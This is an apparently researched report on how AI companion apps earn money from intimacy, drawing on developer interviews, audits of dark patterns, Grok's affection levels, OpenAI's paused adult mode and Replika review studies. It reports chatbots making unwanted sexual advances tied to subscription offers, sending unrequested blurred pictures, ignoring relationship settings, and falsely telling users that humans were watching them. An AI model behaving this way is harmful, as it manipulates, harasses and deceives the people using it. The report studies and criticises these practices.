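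Noé Campo built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks and launched it in March 2026. When a reporter spoke to him, almost 400 people were using it, their chats totaled about 5,000 messages, and subscriptions brought in about $100 a month. Subscriptions cost $12.49 or $24.99 a month. Free users can chat with preset characters, including girlfriends, boyfriends and anime figures, but get only ten messages a day. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," Campo said.

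Campo also described a paywall that he placed carefully. Users can choose a custom character's physical traits for free, but the site asks for money when they click "create". By then they have spent time imagining a companion and are one click away from meeting it, so this is when leaving is most frustrating. This kind of locked feature is a teaser in the sense used here, even though no character has flirted with the user.

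He built a system that automatically emails users who haven't replied for several days and refers to their last conversation. His sample message reads "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" The email uses something the user confided as a reason to come back, and once users return, they soon reach the daily limit.

Campo decided that absent users should receive an affectionate email and wrote the code that sends it, so the email has a clear source, unlike a loving message in the middle of a chat.

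Campo called conversion "the ugly part". By his figures, Seewa earns about $100 a month from 400 users, which equals eight subscribers (2%) at $12.49 a month or four (1%) at $24.99. Its conversion rate is therefore at most about 2%, close to RevenueCat's typical 2.1% for freemium apps of all kinds.

The comparison is loose because RevenueCat counts people who subscribe within 35 days of installing an app, while Campo's figures are a snapshot of a service a few months old. The service had eight subscribers, so one cancellation would lower the rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Seewa's numbers show that aggressive limits and affectionate emails do not guarantee a high conversion rate, but not whether the rate would have been lower without them.

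The message count suggests that most Seewa users left before the daily limit could push them to pay. Five thousand messages among 400 users is about 12 or 13 each since the launch, barely more than one day's free allowance. If the total includes the characters' replies, the average user wrote only about six. A few enthusiasts probably wrote far more, so most users would have written less than the average. This fits RevenueCat's finding that users of subscription apps decide very early, and it explains why a developer in Campo's position would email inactive users to win them back.

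Campo can read every conversation, although the site promises encryption and tells users that their interactions with their companion stay private. He reads the chats to understand his users' psychology, and told the Bureau that some share their daily lives and "get attached". Users can also upload photos, about a third of which the site's software has tagged as intimate. Seeing what people confide and upload gives a developer unusually good information about what they might pay for.

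Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, limits access differently. His users get unlimited free messages, and those who pay get longer responses, more personas and the ability to hold several chats with the same character at once. None of these extras is sexual or romantic in itself, but a user might buy longer replies to improve a romantic story. This is another reason sales data cannot isolate the income that comes from intimacy.

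"People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," Colley said, adding that anyone would be stupid not to. He said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take", so some of them are minors.

Minh Luong, a developer in London, built OpenCharacter and gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a handful of TikTok influencers. Luong says the platform now has 100,000 users, and an undisclosed buyer has acquired it. He had read many of the chats, most of which were romantic or sexual role-play, and found them disturbing. The users seemed fairly young, though he collected no data on age.

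The average user spent about 30 minutes a day on OpenCharacter, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Luong said the impetus was to "just maximise engagement", and that every incentive encourages developers to design for more time in the app. Designing for more time is the opposite of Campo's advice to restrict free use.

Luong and Campo could both be right about their own businesses. OpenCharacter let people connect AI models of their choice, including ones without safety restrictions, so long chats may have cost Luong little. A large, active user base can also make a platform easier to sell. Campo, by contrast, has to cover the cost of free conversations from about $100 a month. Luong did not explain how OpenCharacter earned money, so his remark is evidence about the pressure to keep people talking, and only indirect evidence about selling romance.

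Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, told the Bureau that companion companies can monetise the emotional intensity of a relationship, whereas social media companies sell attention. His firm represents around 50 clients over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, so he has an interest in the dispute. Luong's figures measure attention, in minutes and hours, but Campo's emails are closer to what Bergman describes because their appeal depends on an existing relationship.

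Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, was the most worried about safety. The couple review flagged conversations themselves. "If you just look for money, then you drop all guardrails," he said of the sector, and he called that irresponsible. AICHIKI had raised its minimum age from 13 to 16. But Fancsiki said stronger age checks would only drive users away. That is a problem for a small developer when users can switch to an app that only requires them to tick a box.

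These accounts are more credible than most company statements because they embarrass the people who gave them. But they come from interviews with only four small developers, and an app that earns $100 a month is weak evidence of how the 34 leading apps behave. Between them, the developers describe message limits, a paywall at a frustrating moment and emails that use affection to bring people back. The article does not quote any of them saying that a character makes a sexual advance in order to sell something. The interviews are therefore direct evidence that some developers knowingly build a business around attachment, but not that they use sexual escalation as a sales method.

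### xAI's companions

xAI, the maker of the Grok assistant, built explicit behaviour into a system of relationship levels. It launched its companions in July 2025 for people who paid for SuperGrok, its subscription. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes the first two characters, an anime girlfriend called Ani and a foul-mouthed red panda called Bad Rudy. xAI designed both to change as a user builds a "relationship" with them, and in Ani's case this means that the character becomes sexually explicit.

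Euronews (2025) reported that Ani had an "affection system", in which the user's choices in conversation influence whether she blushes or sends a heart. The character could also make sexual remarks outside the explicit level. An employee of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, got such remarks with little effort before turning on its "spicy" mode.

The most detailed test is *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media and technology for families. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its testers used Grok on free and paid plans, through accounts registered to teenagers and accounts with false adult ages. They found that the relationship level rises when the user spends time talking and does things the companion "likes". Regular use keeps up a "streak", which unlocks clothing for the companion. The app also sends notifications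 inviting the user to continue a conversation, including a sexual one, and Ani steers chats toward sexual content.

Common Sense Media describes full access to the companions as a premium feature, though free users could try the basics. It says users raise the closeness level through use, so subscribers pay for access but still have to keep coming back to build closeness.

At launch, users had to pay before Ani became more intimate with them, the reverse of the usual order, so escalation could help only with renewals. Once free users had some access, Ani's flirtation could also encourage them to upgrade. The tests do not establish whether a request for payment ever interrupted a romantic scene, which would be the clearest sign that the flirtation was a teaser for the paid version. They do show that xAI chose to reward frequent use with closeness, since it had to program the levels and streaks.

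Common Sense Media attributes this to profit, arguing that the company would go out of business if users did not return. That goes too far for xAI, which also sells a general assistant and could survive without Ani. A weaker version of the argument is sound, because subscribers who leave lose the relationship level and wardrobe they have built up, which makes cancelling harder.

xAI seems to have given no public reason for offering romantic companions. When Euronews looked into age limits, the only answer came from Grok itself, whose reply stated that the explicit version needs a user's command and age authentication. A chatbot's description of its own product is weak evidence, and Common Sense Media found in its later tests that the Grok website did not ask users' ages at all.

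In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and xAI responded by limiting image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). The separate Grok app still made images for free. Common Sense Media accused xAI of profiting from the demand instead of stopping it. Requiring payment can deter abuse by tying an account to a card, but it also gives people who want such images a reason to subscribe. The episode did not involve a companion chatbot, so it is evidence about charging for sexual content but not about escalation.

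SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing. SpaceX lists Grok's racier features as a possible liability in the listing documents. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a passage that describes the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode as designed for more candid and irreverent output. Companies have to disclose such risks by law, so the passage does not mean that SpaceX planned to drop the modes.

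xAI's companions seem to be gone. Common Sense Media could still test them in January 2026, but *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* reports that the mode later disappeared. xAI does not appear to have explained the removal publicly, so we can't tell whether the companions earned too little, cost too much or had become an embarrassment.

### OpenAI's plan for erotica

OpenAI announced similar content but never released it. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". The announcement drew immediate criticism, and Altman defended it within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He also said that the change would not turn ChatGPT into a pornography generator, according to the technology site TechSpot.

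Altman justified the plan by citing adult freedom rather than revenue. The plan also resembled openly selling erotic content more than teasing users with it, since adults would have had to verify their age and then ask for it. Reports on the plan mention neither a separate price nor a character that would initiate erotic conversation.

OpenAI first scheduled the "adult mode" for December 2025 and then for the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the launch again. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reports that the company cited more urgent work and said that getting the experience right would take more time. Later that month, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely.

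OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was holding off because it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). TechSpot reports that the company also cited a refocus on other products, the reason it had just given for closing its video app Sora.

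The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers struggled to make a model trained to avoid sexual content produce it reliably, and that training data with sexual material also led to output about illegal acts. It also reports that advisers warned erotic conversations could create unhealthy attachments with serious effects on mental health, and that some employees doubted the feature served the company's mission.

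Age checks were another obstacle. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of asking everyone for identity documents, and in internal tests the system was wrong about 10% of the time. That figure combines adults wrongly locked out with minors wrongly let in, so it does not measure how many minors would have got through. Letting minors in is a much more serious mistake, and even a small rate would affect a great many children on a service as large as ChatGPT.

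Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors questioned risking the company's reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". This is compatible with Zilan Qian's prediction of "quick money", since a sum can arrive quickly and still be small for a company of this size.

Sensor Tower's figures make the investors' view plausible. All companion apps together earned $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, while ChatGPT's mobile app earned nearly $1.3 billion in one quarter. If ChatGPT had taken over the entire companion market in the app stores, its mobile revenue would have risen by about 12%. Web payments would add to that, and erotica might have kept some existing subscribers from leaving. But erotica would also have put at risk everything else OpenAI sells, including its business with large companies.

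Small developers such as Campo have the opposite incentives. His entire business earns about $100 a month, so ten more subscribers would double his income, and he has no corporate customers to lose. If investors and business clients discourage large companies from selling erotic companionship, much of the market will stay with developers who have less to lose and face less scrutiny.

In September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still refused requests for erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. The hold covers only explicit content. Some people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had romances with general assistants, and OpenAI's decision does not prevent subscribers from paying to continue such a romance.

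## Audits of what companion apps show and say

Two research teams have used the walkthrough method to examine what users of the leading apps see. In this method, a researcher follows a fixed script while using an app and records what it shows. Interviews with developers help explain why an app might charge for closeness, but they cannot establish what users of the leading apps see.

Ben Light, Jean Burgess and Stefanie Duguay set out the walkthrough method in 2018. The researcher goes through an app as an ordinary user would, from signing up to everyday use to leaving. The sign-up screens suggest what kind of use the company expects, the menus suggest which activities it encourages, and the exit process suggests how it tries to keep people. A walkthrough describes an app's design but cannot measure how users respond to it. For example, a researcher can report that the "subscribe" button is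 large and the button to decline is a small "X", but not how many people subscribe because of the difference.

### Five apps in depth, thirty without paying

Rauh and colleagues listed more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focused on simulated relationships and let people customize the character. These were Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The findings describe the apps as they were in November 2025.

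A researcher went through each app on an Android phone in three rounds. In the first, they opened an account and created a character. In the second, they tried the menus, shops and games, sent a few messages, and used the memory, voice and image features. In the third, they bought a little in-app currency and a subscription, tried what these unlocked, and then cancelled the subscription. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent.

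The team then watched the recordings using a list of questions, such as whether a screen left out a choice that users should have. Two people independently annotated the second and third rounds for each app and then compared their annotations. A greyed-out button and a false statement about a subscription each count as one annotation, so the totals don't measure how much harm a design does.

Brigham and colleagues covered more apps in less depth. In December 2025, one researcher went through 30 apps without paying for anything, and recorded paid features as the apps advertised them. The sample consisted of the ten most reviewed companion apps, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten chosen at random from the remaining 90%.

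The researcher sent each character up to nine messages, taken from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The messages began with "Hi" and "Will you be my friend?". The fifth was "Tell me something sexy", and the last was "im depressed".

### How the apps ask for money

Rauh and colleagues recorded 87 dark patterns in which an app hid, delayed or distorted information the user needed, 100 in the choices the app offered, and 89 that fitted neither group. *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, gives the total as 276.

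| App | Information flow | Choices | Other dark patterns | All dark patterns | Objectification and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 0 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 24 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 2 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 4 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 2 |

Replika had the most dark patterns but no erotic content, so an app can pressure users heavily to spend money without showing new users anything sexual.

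The annotators noted missing information 28 times and unclear information 26 times, but obviously false statements only seven times, five of them in Replika. In more than half of the problems with choices, the app presented the options unequally, mostly through its buttons. The annotators marked dark patterns 15 times on subscription pages and another 20 times in advertisements for subscriptions inside the apps.

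All five apps disclosed prices late. HiWaifu and Nomi, for example, displayed subscriber-only features as if anyone could use them. An audit can record that an app disclosed a price late, but not why. Noé Campo's remarks to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism give a motive, but only for his own site.

Rauh and colleagues do not separately count prices that appear late. The eight entries in their table's "delayed" category cover only information that appears later within the same part of the screen.

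Because the team paid, it could also see what happened after the sale. Replika, Nomi and Paradot left out details of what a subscription included, such as how many images a user could generate. All five apps except Nomi were unclear about how to unsubscribe. The images the researchers generated looked worse than the apps' samples, so people who pay after seeing the samples may be disappointed. Paradot charged the most for the lighter skin tones of a character the team classed as white.

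To see whether users noticed such problems, Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps, posted between April 2025 and April 2026. For each app, a program found the 20 reviews closest in wording to a description of each problem, and the researchers counted how many described that problem. On average, 13.6 of the 20 reviews described crashes and poor performance, compared with 5.5 for missing or misleading information and 6.2 for skewed choices. One Replika reviewer objected to the subscription price because "you don't even get to see what's available".

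These figures do not show what share of users had a complaint, because the researchers looked at only 20 reviews per problem. The search also works better for some problems, such as crashes, than for others, such as dark patterns. Users notice a crash and describe it in plain words, but they may never notice a dark pattern, and they are unlikely to use a term like "choice architecture" in an app store review.

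### Levels, daily rewards and card draws

Paradot users reach higher intimacy levels by earning "relationship points", but their level sometimes jumped without explanation. Users who do not know what raised it cannot easily tell whether affection, time or money will raise it again.

Paradot, Linky and Replika give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky and Paradot also give it to users for turning on notifications. Users collect Linky's daily reward on its subscription screen, so they see the subscription offers again each time. Brigham and colleagues found that users of Anna AI Sweetheart, one of the apps in the larger study, earned one "gem" for every five minutes they spent in the app.

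These rewards mainly encourage people to use the app more. They contribute to sales indirectly, by bringing users back to where things are sold and getting them used to the currency.

Linky's random card draws encourage spending more directly. If a hypothetical card turned up in 2% of draws, users would need 50 draws on average to get it, but 36% would still not have it after 50. Users cannot know the final cost in advance, and each failed draw gives them a reason to try again. Linky also has slot-machine games.

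Linky sells cards by random draw and shows a lot of sexual content. Rauh and colleagues do not report that the cards unlock romantic scenes, and their study does not establish that Linky sells sexual content by random draw.

Brigham and colleagues counted 12 apps with levels in their sample, but some of these levels track a user's standing in the app, for example as a creator of characters. At most 12 apps in the sample therefore have intimacy levels.

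### Paid closeness and paid sex

Apps in the larger sample sold better conversation far more often than they openly sold sex, by 19 to five.

| What Brigham and colleagues found | Ten most reviewed apps | Ten from the rest of the top tenth | Ten from the remaining 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced chat for money | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Openly "spicy" or "NSFW" chat | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| "Spicy" pictures or video, sold or allowed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
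| Levels of any kind | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The 19 apps sold access to more conversation. A user might want unlimited messages for a romance, a fantasy story or small talk, so this amounts to paid closeness only for users who are looking for closeness. Mozilla's *iGirl* (2024) describes a clearer case, an older app in which a "Romantic Partners" status cost about $10 a month and unlocked unlimited role-play.

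The sample overrepresents popular apps. The last column represents about 440 of the 489 apps, so weighting each group by its size raises the estimated share with openly explicit chat from 17% to about 27%. That estimate is very rough because the sample includes only ten apps from this large group, and the group's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Brigham and colleagues warn against treating their counts as representative.

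Both studies covered only apps from the official stores, so they left out web-only services, which may sell sexual content more openly. An app might also sell sexual role-play under a vaguer name, such as "premium chat", and a researcher who does not pay would have trouble finding out.

CHAI was the only app in the larger study that sent, or tried to send, a sexually explicit message. Its age check appeared after "Hi" on an iPhone and after "Tell me something sexy" on an Android phone. The other apps sent nothing explicit even when the researcher asked for something sexy, which is evidence against the idea that most companion characters become explicit within minutes.

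Brigham and colleagues' count of explicit messages is weaker evidence against teasers, because a teaser has to stop short of explicit content in order to sell it. They did not count flirtation, so their figure would miss a coy reply followed by a subscription offer. CHAI's message led to an age check rather than a request for payment. Two other apps showed nude characters unprompted and for free, which may attract users but leaves nothing in those images to unlock.

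### Linky and Replika

Rauh and colleagues made 32 annotations of objectification and erotica. Of these, 24 came from Linky and eight from the other four apps combined, so an average across all five would overstate how much of this content a typical app shows.

Indicator reports, however, that Linky has more than 10 million downloads from Google's store and, citing Sensor Tower, that users spent $700,000 on it in one month across both app stores. That is about 1.4% of the $50 million a month that Sensor Tower estimates all companion apps earned in early 2026.

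Linky and HiWaifu displayed sexualized content on their opening screens. The test account belonged to a man who wanted to chat with women, but sexual content appeared before the researcher had entered that preference. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens. Some messages in the app were explicit, and one offered "nudes".

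The researchers could not always tell who had written these messages. Linky lets people talk to one another as well as to characters, and its notifications do not clearly separate the two. It also rewards users with currency when the characters they create become popular. If sexual characters attract the most attention, users have a reason to make them without any instruction from the company. Linky still chose to recommend this material in its chat list and notifications.

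A suggestive notification can bring a user back to Linky, where the day's free currency is available on the subscription screen. This is the closest the audit comes to showing a complete path from sexual attention to a sales offer, but Rauh and colleagues describe the parts separately and do not report following such a notification to a purchase. Neither team describes a character that makes a sexual advance and then asks for money to continue.

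Replika showed no erotica in the November 2025 audit, in sharp contrast to what UnHerd's writer encountered in 2023. In *How A Week Spent Making Friends With AI Bots Was Scarier*, a journalist's test for Elle, Bates (2025) also found Replika more restrained than its competitors. When she tried to start a sexual scene, her Replika told her to slow down. Stories from 2023 are therefore poor evidence of what Replika showed new users in late 2025.

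Replika had reduced or hidden its sexual content, at least for this account, but it still used a relationship to sell subscriptions, with an affectionate character behind its subscription screens.

The store reviews fit the difference between the two apps. Among the reviews the program retrieved on erotica and stereotypes, the relevant ones were nine negative and three positive reviews of Linky and one negative review of Replika. One reviewer called Linky "by far the most predatory AI app".

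### What a short test with a new account misses

A nine-message test can detect an app that escalates quickly but can miss one that escalates later. Brigham and colleagues got no explicit message from Grok. Common Sense Media, whose testers used Grok more extensively, found that its companion Ani steered chats toward sex. The difference may come from time spent in the app, payment or the kind of messages the testers sent. Whatever the reason, the free walkthrough would have made Grok look tamer than it is.

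Some sales patterns work only after a user has formed a relationship with the companion. The woman whose quarrels with her companion used up her free messages was using BIMOBIMO, and Chen and Hiniker list her relationship as three to six months long. A new account offers no such attachment to exploit. Rauh and colleagues paid for subscriptions but still could not explore what becomes available at higher relationship levels.

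An app may also treat customers differently depending on who they are. Rauh and colleagues used a man's account and chose women as characters. Brigham and colleagues gave placeholder details and picked the first option for every single-choice question. Neither study can show whether a woman, an older person or someone who says they are lonely would encounter more flirtation or different prices.

*How Deep is Your Love* (Čupková, Masure and Pandelakis, 2026) took a looser approach. The three design researchers spent five days in January 2025 with 11 services, most of them built for romance. They used three invented users, one looking for sex, one for casual chat that might become romantic, and one for care or counselling. They followed no fixed script and wrote openly about their own reactions, so their results are harder to compare or repeat.

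Masure's and Čupková's conversations went further than nine standard messages could. Blush, a dating simulator, turned to erotic scripting almost immediately. When Masure tried to slow things down, the character pressed him to "share some naughty ideas". On Chub AI, Čupková wanted witty conversation that might lead to romance, but sexual content overwhelmed it.

These examples are good evidence that some romance chatbots escalate against a user's wishes. They provide little evidence about how the average companion app behaves, because the researchers looked specifically for dating services. In the researchers' account, neither advance ends in a request for payment.

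In one exchange that ran against the company's interests, Pandelakis asked a Kindroid character for nude pictures and pointed out that he was paying for the service. The character refused and described itself as "a person with feelings and boundaries". A company that sells subscriptions cannot always make its language model deliver what subscribers expect.

Both walkthrough studies also go out of date quickly, because an app can change its model, prices or filters overnight and the recordings show only the version the researchers used. Brigham and colleagues note that Character.AI began requiring age checks by an outside company after their test.

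### Where marketing becomes manipulation

Rauh and colleagues' annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276 dark patterns. Excluding those would leave 253. The number of disagreements is low partly because each pair discussed its annotations before recording one, so it does not measure how often two people would spot the same problem independently. The team did not aim for full agreement.

Most of the annotators' disagreements over choices were about degree. Shops have always made the "buy" button easy to find, and the annotators had no exact threshold for when this becomes harmful. They also disagreed about locking features behind levels and rewarding users for inviting friends. They could not agree whether the lack of a warning on the card draws was itself a dark pattern.

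The annotators also disagreed about a character that thanked the user for a purchase. The message could be ordinary politeness, like a shop assistant's thank-you, but thanks from a character the user cares about can also turn spending into a way of getting affection, especially if the warmth comes only after a purchase. The disagreement is reasonable because a single message cannot show which is happening.

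In the dispute most relevant to monetized intimacy escalation, a character made an encounter more sensual by teasing the user, who had been talking about something else. One view was that this was a tactic to increase engagement, and the other was that it was acceptable if the user had set the character to be "flirty". The paper does not name the app, and it lists the case under human-like design, so the count of erotica may not include this case.

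A user who chooses a "flirty" setting gives some permission for flirtation, but only weak permission for an advance at any moment, and none for a sale they did not expect. Settings are also not fully reliable. Bates started a sexual scene with a Nomi character on the friendship setting, then asked it why it had become sexual with her. It replied that it wanted to get closer to her, "even if it means ignoring the app settings for now". The character failed to keep to the setting, but it did not make an unprovoked advance.

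The audit does not fully support AI Accountability Lab's argument that including designs already known to be manipulative is enough to show a designer's intent to increase spending and engagement. The audit's counts use a definition of dark patterns that does not consider intent, and a small developer may simply copy a standard subscription screen. Intent is easier to infer when someone had to build the feature for that purpose, as with a relationship score or currency placed on a subscription page. In its brief, the Lab also concedes that it is difficult to confirm how effectively these designs manipulate users.

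### Pictures that cost money and that nobody requested

Neither walkthrough study describes a character that sends a locked picture without being asked. The most direct recent account comes from Bates, who tried Replika, Kindroid, EVA AI, Nomi, Chai and other apps. She writes that many companions begin a sexual role-play, stop abruptly and demand an upgrade to a costly premium package. She reports that others send blurred "nude selfies" that users must pay to unlock.

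This account comes from a named journalist and describes the full sales pattern, including the teaser and the paywall. But Bates does not say which apps did this or whether the user had asked for the pictures. She had also set out to start sexual scenes to see how the characters would respond. Her article is good evidence that some apps sold intimacy this way in 2025, but weaker evidence that the characters initiated it.

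Čupková and colleagues found related behaviour in two apps. On Nastia, Čupková asked a character playing a therapist for a selfie, and it sent a nude. The researchers do not mention a charge for the picture.

Pandelakis was using a "dating coach" mode on Dialogue when the app, unprompted, offered him the option to give the character a gift, with lingerie among the choices. He picked an "ugly sweater" instead, and the character sent a selfie wearing it. The account gives no price, so it is unclear whether the picture was for sale.

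User complaints are weaker evidence of the same pattern. The Hindu reported that some users of ChaChat, a role-play app, said it had sent them photos of women in underwear, while others said they had been blackmailed and scammed for money. These seem to be separate complaints, and nothing in them shows that the app sent users the photos to get them to pay. The locked voice messages that Muldoon and Parke describe fit the pattern better because users had not requested them, but this evidence also comes from users' reports rather than a controlled test.

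Many websites that rank "AI girlfriend" apps describe in detail the pictures that the chatbots send during conversations. Some of these sites earn a commission when a reader subscribes, which gives them a reason to make the apps sound more exciting than they are. Auditors can use these descriptions to decide where to look, but a reliable finding would need a dated recording that shows the conversation before the picture arrived, the picture and its price.

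## What users report in reviews, diaries and interviews

The best evidence that Replika paired sexual advances with sales offers comes from its users' reviews on Google Play. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi identified 800 complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot among 154,315 English reviews posted in the US version of the store between September 2017 and October 2023. In 93 of those complaints, the reviewer described a romantic or sexual advance followed by a subscription offer.

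The researchers first removed 51,730 reviews shorter than six tokens or longer than 68 (a token is a word or part of a word). The short ones lacked context, and the long ones would have cost too much to process. A program that classifies the tone of a text then picked out 35,105 negative reviews. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, defined as unwanted sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Human annotators checked the flagged reviews and discarded 240.

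They checked only a test sample of the roughly 34,000 reviews the model had rejected, so 800 is probably an undercount. The length limit may also have removed some of the most useful reviews, since people who describe everything from the first greeting to the price tend to write longer reviews.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
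| Unwanted photos, sent or requested by the chatbot | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances followed by a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, downvotes or commands that failed to stop the behaviour | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Role-play that made the user uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Harassment, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

A review could fall into more than one category. The counts add up to 880, 80 more than the number of reviews, so between 119 and 199 reviews described a subscription offer, an unwanted photo or both.

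Some of the photo complaints describe the full sales pattern. The chatbot sent a blurred picture that the user could recognize as sexual, and an advertisement for the premium plan followed. One reviewer was offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message, because the character "missed me". Another was asking what they considered important questions when sexual pictures arrived, along with a prompt to subscribe. A third reported that the app tried to sell a $110 subscription for nude pictures before it had even said hello. (Namvarpour and colleagues reworded the reviews they quote so that nobody can trace the reviewers.)

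In these accounts, unlike in the app audits and Bates's article, users say that the picture came unrequested and had a price. A reviewer may leave out their own flirting, and nobody can check the conversation. But so many strangers are unlikely to have invented the same unusual detail, a blurred picture attached to a subscription offer. Namvarpour and colleagues do not count the blurred pictures separately, so the number of complete cases is unknown.

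### Why the percentages are not rates

The 93 complaints about subscription offers look common or very rare depending on the number they are divided by.

| Compared with | Number of reviews | The 93 complaints as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Coded complaints of sexual harassment | 800 | 11.6% |
| Negative reviews within the length limits | 35,105 | 0.26% |
| All reviews within the length limits | 102,585 | 0.09% |
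| All reviews collected | 154,315 | 0.06% |

The table doesn't show how often Replika did this, because no row gives the share of the app's users in a given period who received such an offer.

The 11.6% covers only people who had already complained of sexual harassment, so it does not mean that one Replika user in nine received a paid advance. Excluding the 317 vague complaints raises the share to 19%.

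The 0.06% could be far too low. The numerator includes only complaints in negative reviews of a certain length, while the denominator includes all reviews, thousands of them from the years before Replika could send erotic pictures. Most people who review an app also mention only one or two things about it. For illustration, suppose 2,000 of 10,000 reviewers had received a paid advance, and six of them complained about it in reviews that passed the filters. Complaints would make up 0.06% of reviews, although 20% of reviewers had received a paid advance.

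Reviews also overrepresent bad experiences, because angry users are more likely to write them than contented ones. Nobody knows how large this error is, or the one in the other direction. Dozens of people reported an advance tied to a sale, which is enough to rule out a single malfunction, but the reviews can't show what share of users it happened to.

### The rise in complaints in late 2022

Namvarpour and colleagues also calculated the share of each month's reviews that complained of sexual harassment, which ranged from zero to a peak of 2.97%. The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of all reviews over the whole period, so if the monthly shares were also calculated from all reviews, the peak was almost six times the average.

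The paper's text dates the peak in the share of complaints to December 2023, which cannot be right because the data end in October 2023. The month was almost certainly December 2022. The paper places the peak just before the press began reporting on Replika's sexual behaviour in early 2023, and its timeline of app updates links the highest share of complaints to an update in December 2022.

According to an update log compiled by users, Replika's characters could send selfies from around September 2022, though at first only female characters could send erotic ones. Complaints surged, and they peaked in December, when male characters became able to send erotic selfies too. Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, following action by Italy's data protection authority.

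This sequence is fairly strong evidence that the selfie feature caused part of the surge. Complaints rose when the feature arrived, rose again when it expanded and fell when the company cut back sexual content. Press coverage came later, so it cannot explain the rise, though it may have affected what people wrote in 2023. The link is especially direct for complaints about pictures, because the app could not charge for erotic selfies without being able to send them.

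The series is weaker evidence about selling. It combines all 800 complaints, including the many that mention no subscription, and the researchers do not plot the 93 separately. Replika had also drawn some such complaints every year since its release in 2017, and they had become more frequent as the company moved from scripted lines to language models. So even if the surge matched the selfie updates perfectly, it would be unclear how much of it came from a sales campaign and how much from a chatbot that had become more sexual in general.

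### Advances that ignored "friend" and "brother"

Replika let users choose what kind of relationship they wanted, and some choices cost money. One reviewer picked the "brother" option to avoid flirting, but the character flirted anyway. Another, who had chosen a friend, received "romantic selfies" while upset about a boyfriend. Downvoting messages or telling the chatbot to stop did not reliably work either.

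Romantic advances toward users who had just paid for a brother look more like a model failing to follow its instructions than a planned sales approach. A company that only wanted to sell romance would have reason to target free users who had not chosen a relationship, but it would gain little by pestering someone who had just paid for a different one, and it would risk a cancellation. Another reviewer paid $5 for "Romantic Partner" and then complained that the character assaulted them in role-play. Since that person had already bought the romance, the company had nothing obvious left to sell them through the character's aggression.

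Namvarpour and colleagues attribute harassment by chatbots to biased algorithms, flawed training data and design failures that cause harm unintentionally. This explanation fits the case of the paying user whose chatbot "brother" made romantic advances, but not that of a blurred picture with a subscription offer, because someone had to blur the picture, add the button and set the price.

The two explanations can also work together. Reviewers reported that Replika seemed to detect sexual keywords and reserve those conversations for subscribers. One could not mention a "somewhat sexual" problem without hitting the paywall. If such a filter also checked the chatbot's own messages, an unscripted advance would automatically trigger a subscription offer. The company would then be selling subscriptions through advances it had not planned, at least until complaints made the pattern obvious. This is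 a guess about the software, but it would explain why the same app flirted with users who had paid for it not to.

Namvarpour and colleagues reproduce three Facebook advertisements from the summer of 2024 that promote flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. Facebook's public archive lists Replika as the payer. The researchers argue that the advertisements make Luka, Replika's developer, responsible for the chatbot's behaviour. Their argument would be stronger with advertisements from 2022, when complaints peaked.

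Reviews are better evidence of what appeared on the screen than of why it appeared. Some reviewers said the chatbot told them that human staff were typing its messages and watching them through the camera, and they believed it. The chatbot probably did write this, but the claim was probably false. Similarly, a reviewer who calls the advances a scheme to make money saw the blurred picture and the price but is inferring the scheme.

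Newer reviews raise a different kind of payment complaint, about billing problems that any subscription app could have. In Google Play reviews from 2025 and 2026 collected by Rauh and colleagues, a Linky user wrote that "you can't cancel subscriptions", and a Nomi user reported paying but still being unable to use the features the subscription promised.

### What 16 people in AI relationships described

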